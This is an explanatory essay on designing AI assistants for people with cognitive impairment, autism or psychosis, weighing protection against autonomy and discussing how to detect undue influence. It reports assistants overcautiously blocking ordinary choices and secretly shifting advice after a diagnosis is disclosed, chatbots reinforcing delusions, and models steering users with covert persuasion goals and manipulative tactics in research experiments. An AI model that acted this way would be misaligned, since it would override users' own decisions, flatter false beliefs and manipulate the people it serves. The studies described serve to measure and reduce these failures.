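In 2020, Tanis and Lewis applied the dignity of risk to AI. This is the principle that people with disabilities may take reasonable risks and make mistakes as others do. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, the study of AI health systems for people with cognitive impairment, reports that they argued against shielding people with cognitive disabilities from all risk. People get little practice at making good decisions if they are never allowed to make a bad one. What they want also often involves risk. Ana, for example, can't go to the coast without spending money she may need in January.

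The principle has two weaknesses. It covers only "reasonable" risks, so somebody else may decide which risks qualify, a test that other adults don't face before they buy a motorcycle. A provider that doesn't want to pay for safeguards could also use the principle to excuse neglect, by claiming that it left them out to respect its users.

### Warning, slowing down and blocking

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to pay for the hotel room. It could warn her that the hotel keeps the deposit if she cancels. It could slow her down by asking her to confirm tomorrow, or block her by refusing to pay.

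A warning leaves the decision with Ana if it is true and she is free to ignore it. It becomes substitute decision-making when the assistant repeats it until she gives up, or when she takes it as an order. A message worded as a warning had this effect on a 68-year-old woman in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*. It told her not to handle an issue herself and to contact her family. "I didn't fully understand, but I stopped anyway," she said.

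A delay supports a person's decision if she can use the time to think or ask someone, but it replaces her decision if, for example, the hotel she wants to book fills up while she waits, or if the extra steps are so tiring that she drops the plan.

When an assistant blocks an action, it replaces the user's decision with its own, unless the user asked for the block in advance, for instance by telling the assistant to refuse any purchase over $200 after midnight. How much a block takes away also depends on whether the user can act without the assistant. If it won't pay for a hotel, the user can still phone the hotel and pay by card. But if it controls the only way to change a setting, the user can't change that setting at all.

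### Five kinds of protection

For *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, researchers interviewed 31 people with cognitive impairment and 14 caregivers, each of whom described one other person. All 45 people with impairments were 60 or older. They used medical question-answering assistants, health apps, memory exercises and chatbots for company. The researchers identified five ways in which these systems intervened:

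- They limited what the AI said. A man who asked whether his dizziness was serious learned only that there were many possible causes and that he should contact a doctor.
- They brought in another person. One assistant told a man to show its answer to his daughter and not decide by himself.
- They kept the user thinking. When a man couldn't find his medicine, the assistant asked whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before, and he gradually remembered.
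- They limited the relationship. Some chatbots paused long conversations or suggested another activity. One man joked that the robot "will actually push me away."
- They disclosed risks and offered controls. Apps announced that they were recording, for example, and let users or relatives change permissions.

The researchers classify prompts that keep people thinking as support for understanding and the other four as protection. Users often valued the protection. The man with dizziness trusted the assistant more because it didn't pretend to know the cause. But he resented having to consult his family about things he could decide himself: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity."

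The clearest case of overprotection involved a 60-year-old man with mild impairment who wanted to change the time of a reminder. The app required his family to confirm the change. When he tried anyway, it required a second person's face recognition, so he could not continue until someone else was in the room. The researchers note that this also let him keep using the app in conditions its designers considered safe. That is a weak reason to restrict changes to most reminders, because a wrong time does little harm and he could have changed it back. If the reminder was for a medicine with strict timing, the app could have asked him what the new time would mean for his doses.

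The same man disliked the endless questions from systems designed to keep him thinking. "This kind of care makes me suffocate," he said. Even helping people understand a decision can therefore drive them away from it. A woman with mild impairment complained that tasks she could once finish alone now took many steps and involved other people.

### What caregivers can and can't report

Nearly all participants with mild impairment and many with moderate impairment described conflicts like these, but those with severe impairment rarely did. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* concludes that protective measures support people with severe impairment but can restrict those with mild impairment.

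The claim about restriction is well supported, because people with mild impairment described it themselves. The claim about severe impairment is much weaker, because all 11 people with severe impairment were described only by a caregiver, while all 22 with mild impairment spoke for themselves. The study therefore can't separate the effect of severity from the effect of who was talking. Caregivers also have a personal interest in these systems, which give them more control and reassurance. Doctors saw the patients mainly in clinics, while relatives saw them at home, so even two caregivers might describe the same behavior differently.

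The researchers acknowledge much of this. They asked caregivers to report what they had observed, not what the person felt, and they warn that silence does not show the conflict has gone away. People with severe impairment used AI less often and for simpler tasks, and caregivers frequently operated it for them, which left them little occasion to complain about it. "We basically click for him, and he just follows," one relative said.

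Some people welcome more restriction as their condition changes. A 69-year-old man with moderate impairment said that limited information would once have made him angry but was now "just right for me." His account is better evidence than a caregiver's would be, but it is only one man's. The study relied on people's memories of using the systems and did not measure whether the restrictions prevented harm.

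### When a diagnosis changes the advice

An assistant can also protect people by changing its advice without telling them. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens when a user mentions being autistic.

The researchers took 12 stereotypes about autistic people from earlier research, such as being introverted, obsessive, dangerous or uninterested in romance. For each stereotype, they had language models write 120 everyday dilemmas in the form "Should I do A or B?" To check that a dilemma captured the stereotype, they compared the advice for users who said they had the trait with the advice for users who claimed the opposite. Then they compared the advice for users who said they were autistic with the advice for users who did not mention autism. Six models gave about 345,000 answers in all.

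Disclosing autism made a statistically significant difference in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. It pushed most models toward caution in four kinds of situations. The percentages below pool the counts for all six models. The effect size, φ, runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

| Cautious advice | Autism not mentioned | Autism disclosed | Largest change in one model | φ across models |
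|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline a social invitation | 35% | 74% | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 16% to 74% | 0.28 to 0.59 |
| Stick with a favorite instead of trying something new | 42% | 82% | Llama 4 Scout, 24% to 79% | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Stay single or skip a date | 34% | 46% | Llama 4 Scout, 49% to 69% | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Avoid a confrontation | 36% | 43% | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 35% to 48% | 0.03 to 0.13 |

The effects of disclosure on advice about invitations and new experiences were large and appeared in every model. The effects on advice about romance and confrontation were smaller, and each was absent in one model. Disclosure made almost no difference to advice about honesty.

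Stereotypes explain only part of this. Disclosing autism made five of the six models less likely to recommend confronting someone, whereas three of the six were more likely to recommend it to users who called themselves dangerous. If the models had simply treated autistic users as dangerous, the advice to both groups should have been similar. General caution toward anyone who mentions autism fits the results better.

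Developers have since replaced these 2024 and 2025 models, so the percentages don't describe current assistants. Wohn and colleagues also forced the models to choose between two options and simulated users who gave only a diagnosis. A real user might add that crowds exhaust her, or that she has been trying to make friends.

### Eleven autistic adults on the cautious advice

Wohn and colleagues showed examples of the results to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about them. When a model discouraged asking someone out, one woman was furious and said such advice could do real harm. A man thought the advice "kind of makes sense" in this scenario. Another man said of the cautious advice, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." One woman appreciated the caution because she didn't want anyone to push her into burnout. Some participants found the same kind of caution helpful in one situation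 and patronizing in another.

Most participants said they would still tell an assistant about their autism when asking for advice about other people. They wanted the disclosure to make some difference to the advice, and several liked the more specific, practical answers that followed. Eugenia Rho, who guided the research, said in Petrova (2026), *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice*, "One user's bias could be another user's personalization."

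This makes it hard to say how much the advice should change, but the problem with changing it secretly is clearer. A user who asks about a party sees one answer and cannot know that she would probably have heard the opposite if she hadn't mentioned her diagnosis. Like the human supporters who narrowed people's options in the pilot programs, the assistant shapes her choice before she makes it. Explanations may not help much. One participant had assumed the models' reasoning was condescending, but changed her mind after reading a considerate-sounding rationale about the autistic person's comfort. That rationale did not mention that the same model would have advised other people differently.

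### When following the user fails

An assistant can also fail by going along with whatever a user says. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (JAMA Psychiatry, 2026), Shen, Hamati and colleagues tested three versions of ChatGPT for this in August 2025. They wrote 79 messages expressing symptoms of psychosis, such as paranoia, hallucinations or inflated self-importance, and 79 ordinary messages of similar length and style. Clinicians rated how appropriate each reply was without knowing which version had produced it.

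The odds of a worse rating were about 26 times higher for psychotic messages than for ordinary ones in the free version, and about 9 times higher in GPT-5 Auto, then the paid default. News reports that called bad replies "26 times more likely" overstated the difference because they treated a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. If 5 percent of ordinary messages had received a poor reply, odds 26 times higher would mean that 58 percent of psychotic ones did, which is less than 12 times the rate. In an exploratory analysis, replies to grandiose messages were rated worse than replies to delusional ones, perhaps because agreeing with grandiose claims looks like encouragement.

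According to Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026), responding well involves recognizing psychosis, not reinforcing it, acknowledging the urgency and offering resources. An assistant can do all of this without taking over the user's decisions. It can also respect a user's wishes without agreeing with a delusion, such as the belief that her neighbors are reading her thoughts.

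The researchers sent each message on its own. One of them, Amandeep Jutla, said this may understate the problem because many reported cases involved very long conversations (Dolan, 2026, *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*). For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages in late 2025. The messages simulated a month of daily contact from a user who slowly slid from stress into psychosis. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, never treated the situation as a mental health problem. GPT-5.1 eventually did, but it never suggested taking a break from the chatbot, even though the chatbot had become part of the user's delusion.

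Claude Haiku 4.5 went to the other extreme. By the third day, the user had said only that he was stressed, had seen suspiciously well-targeted advertisements, and had lain awake thinking about being watched through his devices. The model was already describing this in clinical terms and advising him to stop talking to it, which it did on 28 of the 30 days. Sterna and colleagues call this premature, but they could not measure the harm of a false alarm because their simulated user always became psychotic. Many people who send the same three messages are presumably only tired and annoyed by advertising.

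Because psychosis is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more people by mistake than correctly. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency. Suppose a detector caught all 7 such people among 10,000 users and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest. It would flag about 107 people, about 100 of them by mistake. Asking those 100 people a gentle question would do little harm, but locking them out of their accounts would hurt them.

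*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) found 28 patients in one American medical center's records whose psychosis had worsened alongside chatbot use. Seventeen were in their first psychotic episode, so a safeguard that applied only to people already diagnosed with psychosis would have come too late for most of the 28. The records can't show that chatbots caused the decline, and they leave out anyone whose doctor never asked about AI.

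### A graded rule

If neither constant caution nor constant agreement works, the assistant's response should depend on the decision. Three things matter: how serious the harm could be, whether the person could undo it, and whether she understands it. Severity alone would rule out mountaineering, and a test of understanding for every decision would mean quizzing Ana about a bus ticket. A workable rule would combine them:

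| Possible harm | The person understands the main consequence | She doesn't, even with help |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Help, and mention the risk once | Help, and explain how to undo it |
| Serious but reversible | Warn once, then help | Suggest a smaller or trial version first |
| Serious and hard to reverse | Warn, offer a delay she can decline, then help | Hold off, keep explaining, and suggest a person she trusts |

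Only one of the six boxes lets the assistant block an action, and that action must be its own. This resembles the La Trobe framework's test for overriding a preference. The responses can change as a conversation develops. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that adjusting a chatbot's replies to a running score of delusion-related language substantially reduced the escalation of that language.

Understanding is the factor an assistant could most easily misuse, because if it counted disagreement as confusion, it could hold off on anything it disliked. So it should ask the user what would happen, as Maureen's assistant did about the loan, rather than judge whether her reasons are good. But reciting the consequences isn't enough if she believes they don't apply to her, as with the delirious patient who thought her doctors were impostors.

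Critics of capacity tests will recognize this as another such test. Unlike the legal test, it determines only what the assistant does, and it applies to every user. That defense is convincing while a user has other ways to act, but much less so if her bank closes its branches and the assistant becomes the only practical way for her to move her money.

### A large gift

Suppose Maureen wants to give $15,000 of her $40,000 to Ruth, a neighbor who has driven her to hospital appointments for two years. The assistant tells Maureen that the gift could seriously harm her and that she probably couldn't get the money back. It then asks how she would pay if the roof needed replacing next year.

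If Maureen says she would have $25,000 left and would have to use that, she understands. The assistant offers to wait until tomorrow, and if she declines, it prepares the transfer. It should not require approval from her son Paul, who may hope to inherit the money. If she thinks Ruth will keep the money safe for her, the assistant should hold the transfer and explain the difference between a gift and a deposit. It could suggest $500 now as a thank-you, as long as it doesn't present this as her only choice.

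The rule handles this case well, except that it misses pressure from other people. Maureen could understand everything about the gift and still be making it because Ruth has threatened to stop driving her. A test of understanding won't detect that, so the assistant also needs a way to notice it.

### Stopping medication

Daniel, 34, takes an antipsychotic. He tells his assistant that he wants to stop because he sleeps 12 hours a day and has gained 40 pounds. He knows he became ill the last time he stopped and might lose his job if it happened again. His reasons are ordinary, and he understands the main consequence.

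The assistant can't prevent Daniel from stopping his medication, because he decides whether to take the pills. If it refused to discuss the subject, he would probably stop anyway, with less information. It should tell him plainly that he could relapse, and that he should ask his doctor about a lower dose or another drug before he stops. It can help him write down what he wants to say at the appointment. If he still decides to stop, it can help him plan what to do if he notices early signs of illness.

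Now suppose he writes that he must stop taking the drug because the pharmacist has been replaced and the new one is poisoning him. The harm is the same, but he no longer understands what the drug does for him. The assistant should not help him plan to stop. It should say that it sees no evidence of poisoning, take his fear seriously, and urge him to contact his doctor or someone he trusts today. If he might hurt himself or someone else, it should direct him to emergency help.

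The difficult cases fall between these two, such as a message that mentions both weight gain and an odd taste. Daniel could make them easier by leaving instructions while he is well. He might write that if he ever mentions poison, the assistant should show him this note and offer to call his sister. People can want limits on their own later choices. Graham Morgan, for example, thinks his own compulsory treatment is right. But Morgan's limits come from a legal order that the authorities have to renew. An assistant has no such authority, so Daniel's note should permit a phone call but not, for example, messages that trick him into taking a pill.

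### A risky friendship

Leah, who is 26 and autistic, met her friend Theo at a music night. He drinks a lot and has borrowed money from her three times. He has invited her to go camping with people she doesn't know, and she asks her assistant whether to go.

An assistant that reacted like the models in Wohn and colleagues' audit might guess from her diagnosis that the trip could be overwhelming and tell her to stay home. Under the graded rule, the assistant would focus on what she has described. It could mention the unpaid loans and ask how she would get home if Theo was too drunk to drive. If she has an answer, the assistant would help her pack.

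The rule works least well here because nobody can predict what Theo will do, so Leah can't understand the consequences. The harm may also build up through steps that each look small and reversible. An assistant with a memory can help by adding them up, for example by pointing out that she has now lent him $240 and he has repaid nothing. It should tell Leah, not her parents, unless she has asked it to involve them.

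Staying home also carries a risk. If Leah turns down this trip and the next few invitations, she may end up with no friends. An assistant that considers only the harm from acting will always favor doing nothing, so it also has to consider what she could lose by refusing. But if she says Theo has threatened her, the danger is no longer speculative, and the assistant should say so and offer to help her reach someone.

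### Who sets the threshold

At present, the provider usually decides what counts as serious harm, and sometimes a hospital or a relative does. One woman in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* said that her son had chosen some of her settings and checked what she could turn on. Providers, hospitals and relatives all have a reason to be too careful. People may blame the company or Leah's parents if she gets hurt on the camping trip, but nobody will blame them if she stays home and misses the chance to make friends.

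Users could set the threshold themselves. Participants in Wohn and colleagues' interviews wanted to enter their own traits and goals, or to switch between modes. The researchers suggest a slider between comfort and opportunity, but they recognize that someone asking for help may not know what kind she needs, and that detailed settings take effort. A person in crisis could also turn off the protection she chose when she was well.

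A better arrangement would have the provider publish its default thresholds, so that disability organizations could criticize them, and let each user make the assistant more or less cautious about particular subjects. Relatives could suggest changes but not impose them without legal authority. For the few decisions that are both serious and hard to reverse, a user could choose in advance to delay any loosening of her settings by a day.

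Maureen also needs a way to object when the assistant blocks something she wants to do. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* recommends that systems explain why they stepped in and let users mark decisions as within their own competence. The man with the locked reminder would have needed to see which rule had stopped him and to have a button for confirming that he could manage his own reminders. Pressing it should have been enough, because a change to a reminder is easy to undo. If a $15,000 transfer is blocked, Maureen should be able to reach a person at the bank the same day who can hear her explanation and release the money.

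This still relies on users to complain, and those with the most severe impairments are least able to. Someone independent of the provider and the family should therefore review a sample of blocked actions, including those that nobody disputed. The reviewer should also talk to the user, with help from someone who knows how the user communicates, because a caregiver who says the system works well may mean that it works well for the caregiver.

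## How to detect undue influence on a user's decision

The pressure on Maureen to give away $15,000 could come from Ruth, or from an assistant that has praised Maureen's generosity every evening for a month. The assistant's influence is easier to examine, because the provider has a record of everything it wrote and can ask it the same question hundreds of times to find out what changes its answer. There is no recording of what Ruth said in the car, and she can't be tested in the same way.

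To look for undue influence by an assistant, providers can test its messages, run experiments to find out whether it changes people's minds, and monitor real conversations. An assistant can notice influence by other people only from what the user types.

### Paired tests

Evaluators can test an assistant's messages by counting manipulative cues, such as false urgency or induced guilt, that work by bypassing a person's reasoning. But an assistant can steer someone without using any of these cues. For example, it might recommend a hotel because the hotel pays the assistant's provider, while describing the hotel politely and accurately.

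A paired test can reveal undue influence. The tester writes two versions of a request that differ only in a fact that should not affect the advice, then compares the answers. The audit of advice to autistic users used a similar method.

Suppose Ana asks an assistant which of two similar hotels to book, A or B. A tester prepares two versions of the assistant's background instructions, only one of which mentions that hotel A pays the provider a commission. Because an assistant can answer the same question differently each time, the tester runs each version 200 times. In this made-up example, the assistant recommends hotel A in 140 runs (70 percent) when the instructions mention the commission and in 104 runs (52 percent) when they don't.

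The gap is 18 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance if the tester repeated the whole test, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 200 + 0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 points.

The 95 percent confidence interval, about two standard errors in each direction, runs from about 9 to 27 points. This is strong evidence that the commission changed the advice, although the real effect could be half the measured one. To reduce the margin of error to 5 points, the tester would need about 700 runs of each version.

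The result doesn't show that 52 percent is the right share. Hotel A might be better for Ana, in which case the commission happened to push the assistant toward good advice. The result also doesn't show that she would follow the advice. All 200 runs used the same request, so they don't show that the assistant would treat other requests the same way, and a provider that wants to know about hotel advice in general needs to test many different requests.

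A gap of zero would not rule out undue influence either. If the assistant recommended hotel A 95 percent of the time in both versions, it could be pushing everyone toward hotel A for a reason the tester didn't vary. The fact that the tester varies must also be irrelevant to the choice. If the two versions differed in whether Ana uses a wheelchair, a gap might mean only that one hotel has an elevator and the other doesn't.

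### Google DeepMind's experiments

Researchers have to test an assistant on people to find out whether its messages change what people believe and do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured both the messages and their effects. The team ran nine experiments on the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

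Participants first gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance experiments, for example, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health experiments they chose between two invented food supplements. About a third of the participants then read cards that favored one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative cues. In the other half, they gave it only the covert goal and told it not to deceive anyone or make up information.

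Participants then stated their position again and had a chance to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to talk to an adviser, and they could give up or invest some of their bonus pay.

The table shows odds ratios relative to reading the cards. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common after talking to the model. In each cell, the first figure is for the model told to manipulate and the second is for the model given only the goal. Figures in parentheses were not statistically significant.

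| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the side the model argued for | 2.10, 1.83 | 3.44, 3.05 | 1.42, (0.79) |
| Already leaned that way and became much surer | 1.46, 1.39 | 4.76, 3.53 | (1.04), 0.73 |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | 1.34, 1.25 | (1.20), (1.16) | (1.07), (1.05) |
| Put up bonus money | (1.25), (1.25) | 1.52, 1.38 | (1.16), (1.02) |

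The effects were largest in finance. Among people who had started on the other side, 65 percent switched after talking to the model told to manipulate, compared with 35 percent of those who read the cards. The share who invested their bonus rose less, from 52 to 62 percent. In health, the model given only a goal strengthened people's preferences less than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training made those conversations repetitive, and that the health cards, which looked like customer reviews, were unusually persuasive.

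The researchers counted manipulative cues only in the public policy experiments. Cues appeared in 30.3 percent of the model's responses when it had instructions to use them and in 8.8 percent when it had only the goal. The two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. Participants were less likely to move toward the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when people were already resisting.

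A provider therefore can't rely on counting cues. It could train an assistant to stop using guilt and fear and report a much better score, even though the assistant was just as persuasive as before. Counting changed minds isn't enough either, because someone who switches funds after learning how they work has been persuaded for good reasons. The cards were also one-sided, so the odds ratios measure what a conversation added to reading them, not the model's whole effect.

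In the public policy experiments, asking people whether the assistant was fair would not have exposed undue influence. Participants rated how far the model had given them a "balanced and objective perspective" on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.5 for the model told to manipulate and 3.7 for the model not told to, although both argued for one side.

The experiments don't show how the model would affect Maureen. Akbulut and colleagues recruited participants from websites that pay people to do short tasks, and they leave studying the exploitation of vulnerable populations to future work. They report no separate results for people with dementia or intellectual disabilities. Results can differ a lot between groups, as India's results differed significantly from those of the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. The participants also risked no more than a few dollars, and none had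 relied on the model for a year, as Ana has on her assistant.

### Showing users the tactics

If people often don't notice an assistant steering them, an interface could point it out. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 488 American adults. Each asked an AI agent for advice on a subject they were unsure about. The agent had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering people toward high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money.

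After the agent's third reply, an interface called DISARM warned 238 of the participants that the agent could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. These participants could click on a reply to highlight the manipulative phrase and read how it might be affecting them and what hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 participants talked to the same agent without DISARM.

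Participants' beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points toward the agent's aim on a 100-point scale without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78 percent reduction. Participants who used DISARM also trusted the agent's intentions much less, though DISARM had a smaller effect on whether they planned to follow its advice. About 40 percent of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5 percent challenged the agent's motives.

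This is good evidence that accurate warnings help, but a real assistant would not supply the information that made these warnings accurate. The researchers had the agent choose its tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM displayed that choice. They also had a language model identify tactics from the text alone. Its agreement with two human annotators was 0.106 or less, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two humans' agreement with each other was only 0.352 to 0.486.

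The model that Akbulut and colleagues used to count cues had a similar problem. It was 95 percent accurate on clear examples, but only 57 percent accurate on a harder set that included many borderline cases. Warnings based on such a detector would often be wrong.

False warnings could do harm, and the DISARM experiment can't show how much harm, because every participant talked to a manipulative agent. If a tag appeared under an honest explanation of what a guarantee is, Maureen might ignore the explanation. Smith and colleagues worry that warnings might instead reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative agent. They think the safest response may sometimes be to switch to another assistant or stop using one.

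### Monitoring real conversations

Experiments can't show how often influence happens in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for it in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models rate the conversations and summarize groups of similar ones. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic.

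"Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage" examines conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, or in which a user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the assistant. It uses the term "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user would have wanted otherwise. The potential for false beliefs was severe in about one in 1,300 conversations. Severe potential was less common for moral judgments and personal decisions, but each rate was above one in 10,000. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

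About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of a crisis or an abusive relationship. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation showed disempowerment potential.

Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then came back to say they regretted it. One phrase in the summaries was "It wasn't me." Signs of this type of harm appeared in 0.018 percent of conversations. The true figure is probably higher, since many people who regret a message will not return to tell the assistant. Most users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, however, still held those beliefs.

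Users' ratings would not have led the company to these conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were lower than average only where users had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. Training an assistant to please users could therefore make the problem worse.

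The method also misses influence that builds up slowly, because it examines each conversation separately. In each one, Ana's assistant gives a single polite and accurate reminder about the winter coat. Detecting the pressure would require reading a month of conversations, which would intrude much more on her privacy.

Deference can also look like undue influence. Nerium, the 87-year-old who was relieved to hand decisions to her daughter, might have handed some to an assistant just as gladly. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring is not a problem in itself, but their ratings can't reliably separate a person who chose to defer from one who has given up. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95 percent were within one level of a human's rating on a scale of only four, so a case that a human rated "mild" and the model rated "moderate" counted as a match.

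### How human investigators screen for pressure

Investigators of elder abuse have long had to detect pressure that they did not witness. California law gives them a definition, which FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* reproduces in its January 2025 version. Undue influence is "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and "results in inequity." Anyone deciding whether it occurred must consider four factors:

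- the victim's vulnerability, including illness, disability, isolation, distress or dependency, and whether the influencer knew of it;
- the influencer's apparent authority, for example as a relative, carer, lawyer or spiritual adviser;
- the influencer's tactics, such as controlling the person's medication, sleep, information or contact with others, using affection or intimidation, or making changes in haste or secrecy;
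- the fairness of the result, including what it costs the person and whether it departs from what she previously intended.

All four factors are arguably present in Paul's request that Maureen guarantee his loan. She has mild dementia, he is her son and handles some of her money, he wants her signature by Friday, and she would risk most of her savings for nothing in return. But Paul may be honest and simply afraid of losing a good shop he has found. The factors give an investigator reasons to ask more questions, but they don't settle whether he is unduly influencing her. Under the statute, an unfair result alone is not enough to prove undue influence.

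California's definition is one of several competing legal tests. Because it requires an inequitable result, it probably wouldn't cover the pressure on Ana to buy the coat. The first factor also counts disability as evidence of vulnerability, so an investigator who simply added up the factors would start with one pointing to undue influence whenever the person was disabled.

Quinn, Nerenberg and colleagues (2017) turned the definition into the California Undue Influence Screening Tool, which lists signs under the same four headings. It is for staff of Adult Protective Services, the agencies that investigate suspected abuse of older and disabled adults. To develop it, they held focus groups with 33 people who worked in these services, tried a draft with 15 staff members, and interviewed four experts on elder abuse and two administrators. This process probably produced a sensible checklist,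 but it could not show how often it is right. Quinn and colleagues left later research to test whether two investigators would score the same case alike and whether the tool correctly identifies people under undue influence.

*Cross-validation of the screening scale in an adult protective services sample* (Campbell, Gross and Lichtenberg, 2019) tested a related questionnaire, the Lichtenberg Financial Decision Screening Scale, on 105 new cases from five counties. It applied cutoff scores from an earlier study to examine how useful they were for detecting financial exploitation, which is different from undue influence. A carer who steals a bank card has exploited someone without influencing any of her decisions, while Ana's brother takes nothing from her.

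Human investigators can gather evidence that an assistant lacks by visiting the person, talking to her alone and comparing her account with what others tell them. Adult Protective Services staff can also get training on undue influence, with materials such as APSWI's *APS Investigations Involving Allegations of Undue Influence Trainer Manual* (2023).

### Signs in a conversation

Some of the signs that investigators look for can show up in text, though each also has ordinary explanations:

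| Sign | What the assistant might receive from Maureen | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden reversal | On Thursday she wants to guarantee $10,000, and on Friday the full $25,000 | She thought about it overnight |
| Borrowed wording | "I give this guarantee freely and voluntarily," after months of short, chatty messages | She copied it from the bank's form |
| Secrecy | A request to hide the guarantee from her sister | Her sister gossips |
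| Urgency | A demand to finish everything today | Paul's landlord has another tenant waiting |
| Someone else typing | Unusually good spelling, or a message that refers to "Mum's savings" | Paul is typing what she dictates |

Paul's Friday deadline is a weak sign of undue influence by itself, because people who want to rent a shop often have deadlines. It would be more worrying if Paul had also told Maureen not to discuss the loan with anyone, or if he set a new deadline every time she hesitated.

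A reversal is more informative if the assistant has a record of the user's earlier reasons. On Thursday, Maureen wanted to limit the guarantee because she was determined to stay in her house. If she now writes that she has checked her pension and could manage the repayments, she has addressed her objection. If she writes only that Paul came over last night and she has to sign, the assistant has more reason to ask what happened. The timing was similarly revealing in *Re T*, the blood transfusion case.

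Users can also borrow wording from the assistant. If Maureen tells the bank that she wants to "support Paul's entrepreneurial journey," she may be repeating a phrase the assistant wrote last week. A provider could check for this by comparing users' stated reasons with the assistant's earlier messages.

Of the possible signs of undue influence, evidence that someone else is typing is the most likely to be unfair to disabled users. Caregivers often type for people with severe impairments, so an alarm based on this sign would go off constantly for the people who need the most help. It would be better for the assistant to ask once who is typing and to let supporters identify themselves at the start of a message.

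These signs may all be absent if the influence began long ago. If Paul had controlled his mother's money for ten years, she might agree to the guarantee calmly, in her own words, and without hurry or secrecy.

### Most alarms would be false

Suppose an assistant uses these signs to screen 1,000 financial decisions, 20 of which result from undue influence. It flags 80 percent of the influenced decisions (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 90 percent of the others (its specificity). These numbers are invented and probably generous.

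| | Unduly influenced | Not unduly influenced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14 percent, are correct. As with the psychosis detector, most alarms are false because the problem is rare. An alarm still raises the chance of undue influence from 2 percent to 14 percent, which is high enough to justify asking a question but much too low to justify treating Ruth or Paul as an abuser.

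Better specificity would help most. At 99 percent, the screening would produce about 10 false alarms for the same 16 correct ones. But this would be hard to achieve with signs that human annotators disagree about. Screening only decisions where pressure is more common would also help. If 100 of every 1,000 large gifts to a carer were unduly influenced, the original screening would produce 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones.

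The provider should choose which decisions to screen based on what is at stake and who benefits, not on users' diagnoses, even if screening by diagnosis would raise the share of correct alarms.

### What to do about a warning sign

When tests or monitoring show that the assistant is steering people, the provider should fix it rather than leave users to defend themselves message by message. Smith and colleagues argue that when a user objects or asks for the other side, the system should change its behavior, for example by dropping a hidden aim or presenting competing views.

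When the pressure may come from another person, the assistant can ask the user about it privately, suggest independent advice, or alert someone else. With the screening above, each of these steps would reach 98 people who don't need it for every 16 who do, so the harm it does to those 98 matters a great deal.

Asking the user does the least harm. The assistant might first ask Maureen whether she is alone and whether this is a good time to talk about money. Then it could ask, "If Paul would never know what you chose, would you choose the same thing?" The assistant can ask this without accusing anyone, and the answer separates her wish to help him from her fear of his reaction. If she says she would still sign, the assistant should believe her unless it has a strong reason not to.

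The question will fail if Paul is holding the tablet or reads the conversation later. Maureen may also deny any pressure because she is afraid, or because she doesn't think of it as pressure. The assistant shouldn't store her answer in notes that Paul can open, and it should let her come back to the subject another day.

The assistant can suggest independent advice, so that Maureen can talk to somebody in person. The adviser should have no stake in the loan, which rules out a lawyer Paul has hired and probably the bank employee who sells loans. But if the assistant insists that she get advice, it is blocking her decision.

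When someone has threatened Maureen, the assistant should try to weaken the threat. If Ruth has told Maureen that the hospital trips will stop unless Maureen gives her the $15,000, the assistant can look for hospital transport or a volunteer driver. Explaining the gift again won't help. Once Maureen has another way to get to her appointments, she can decide about the money without worrying about missing them.

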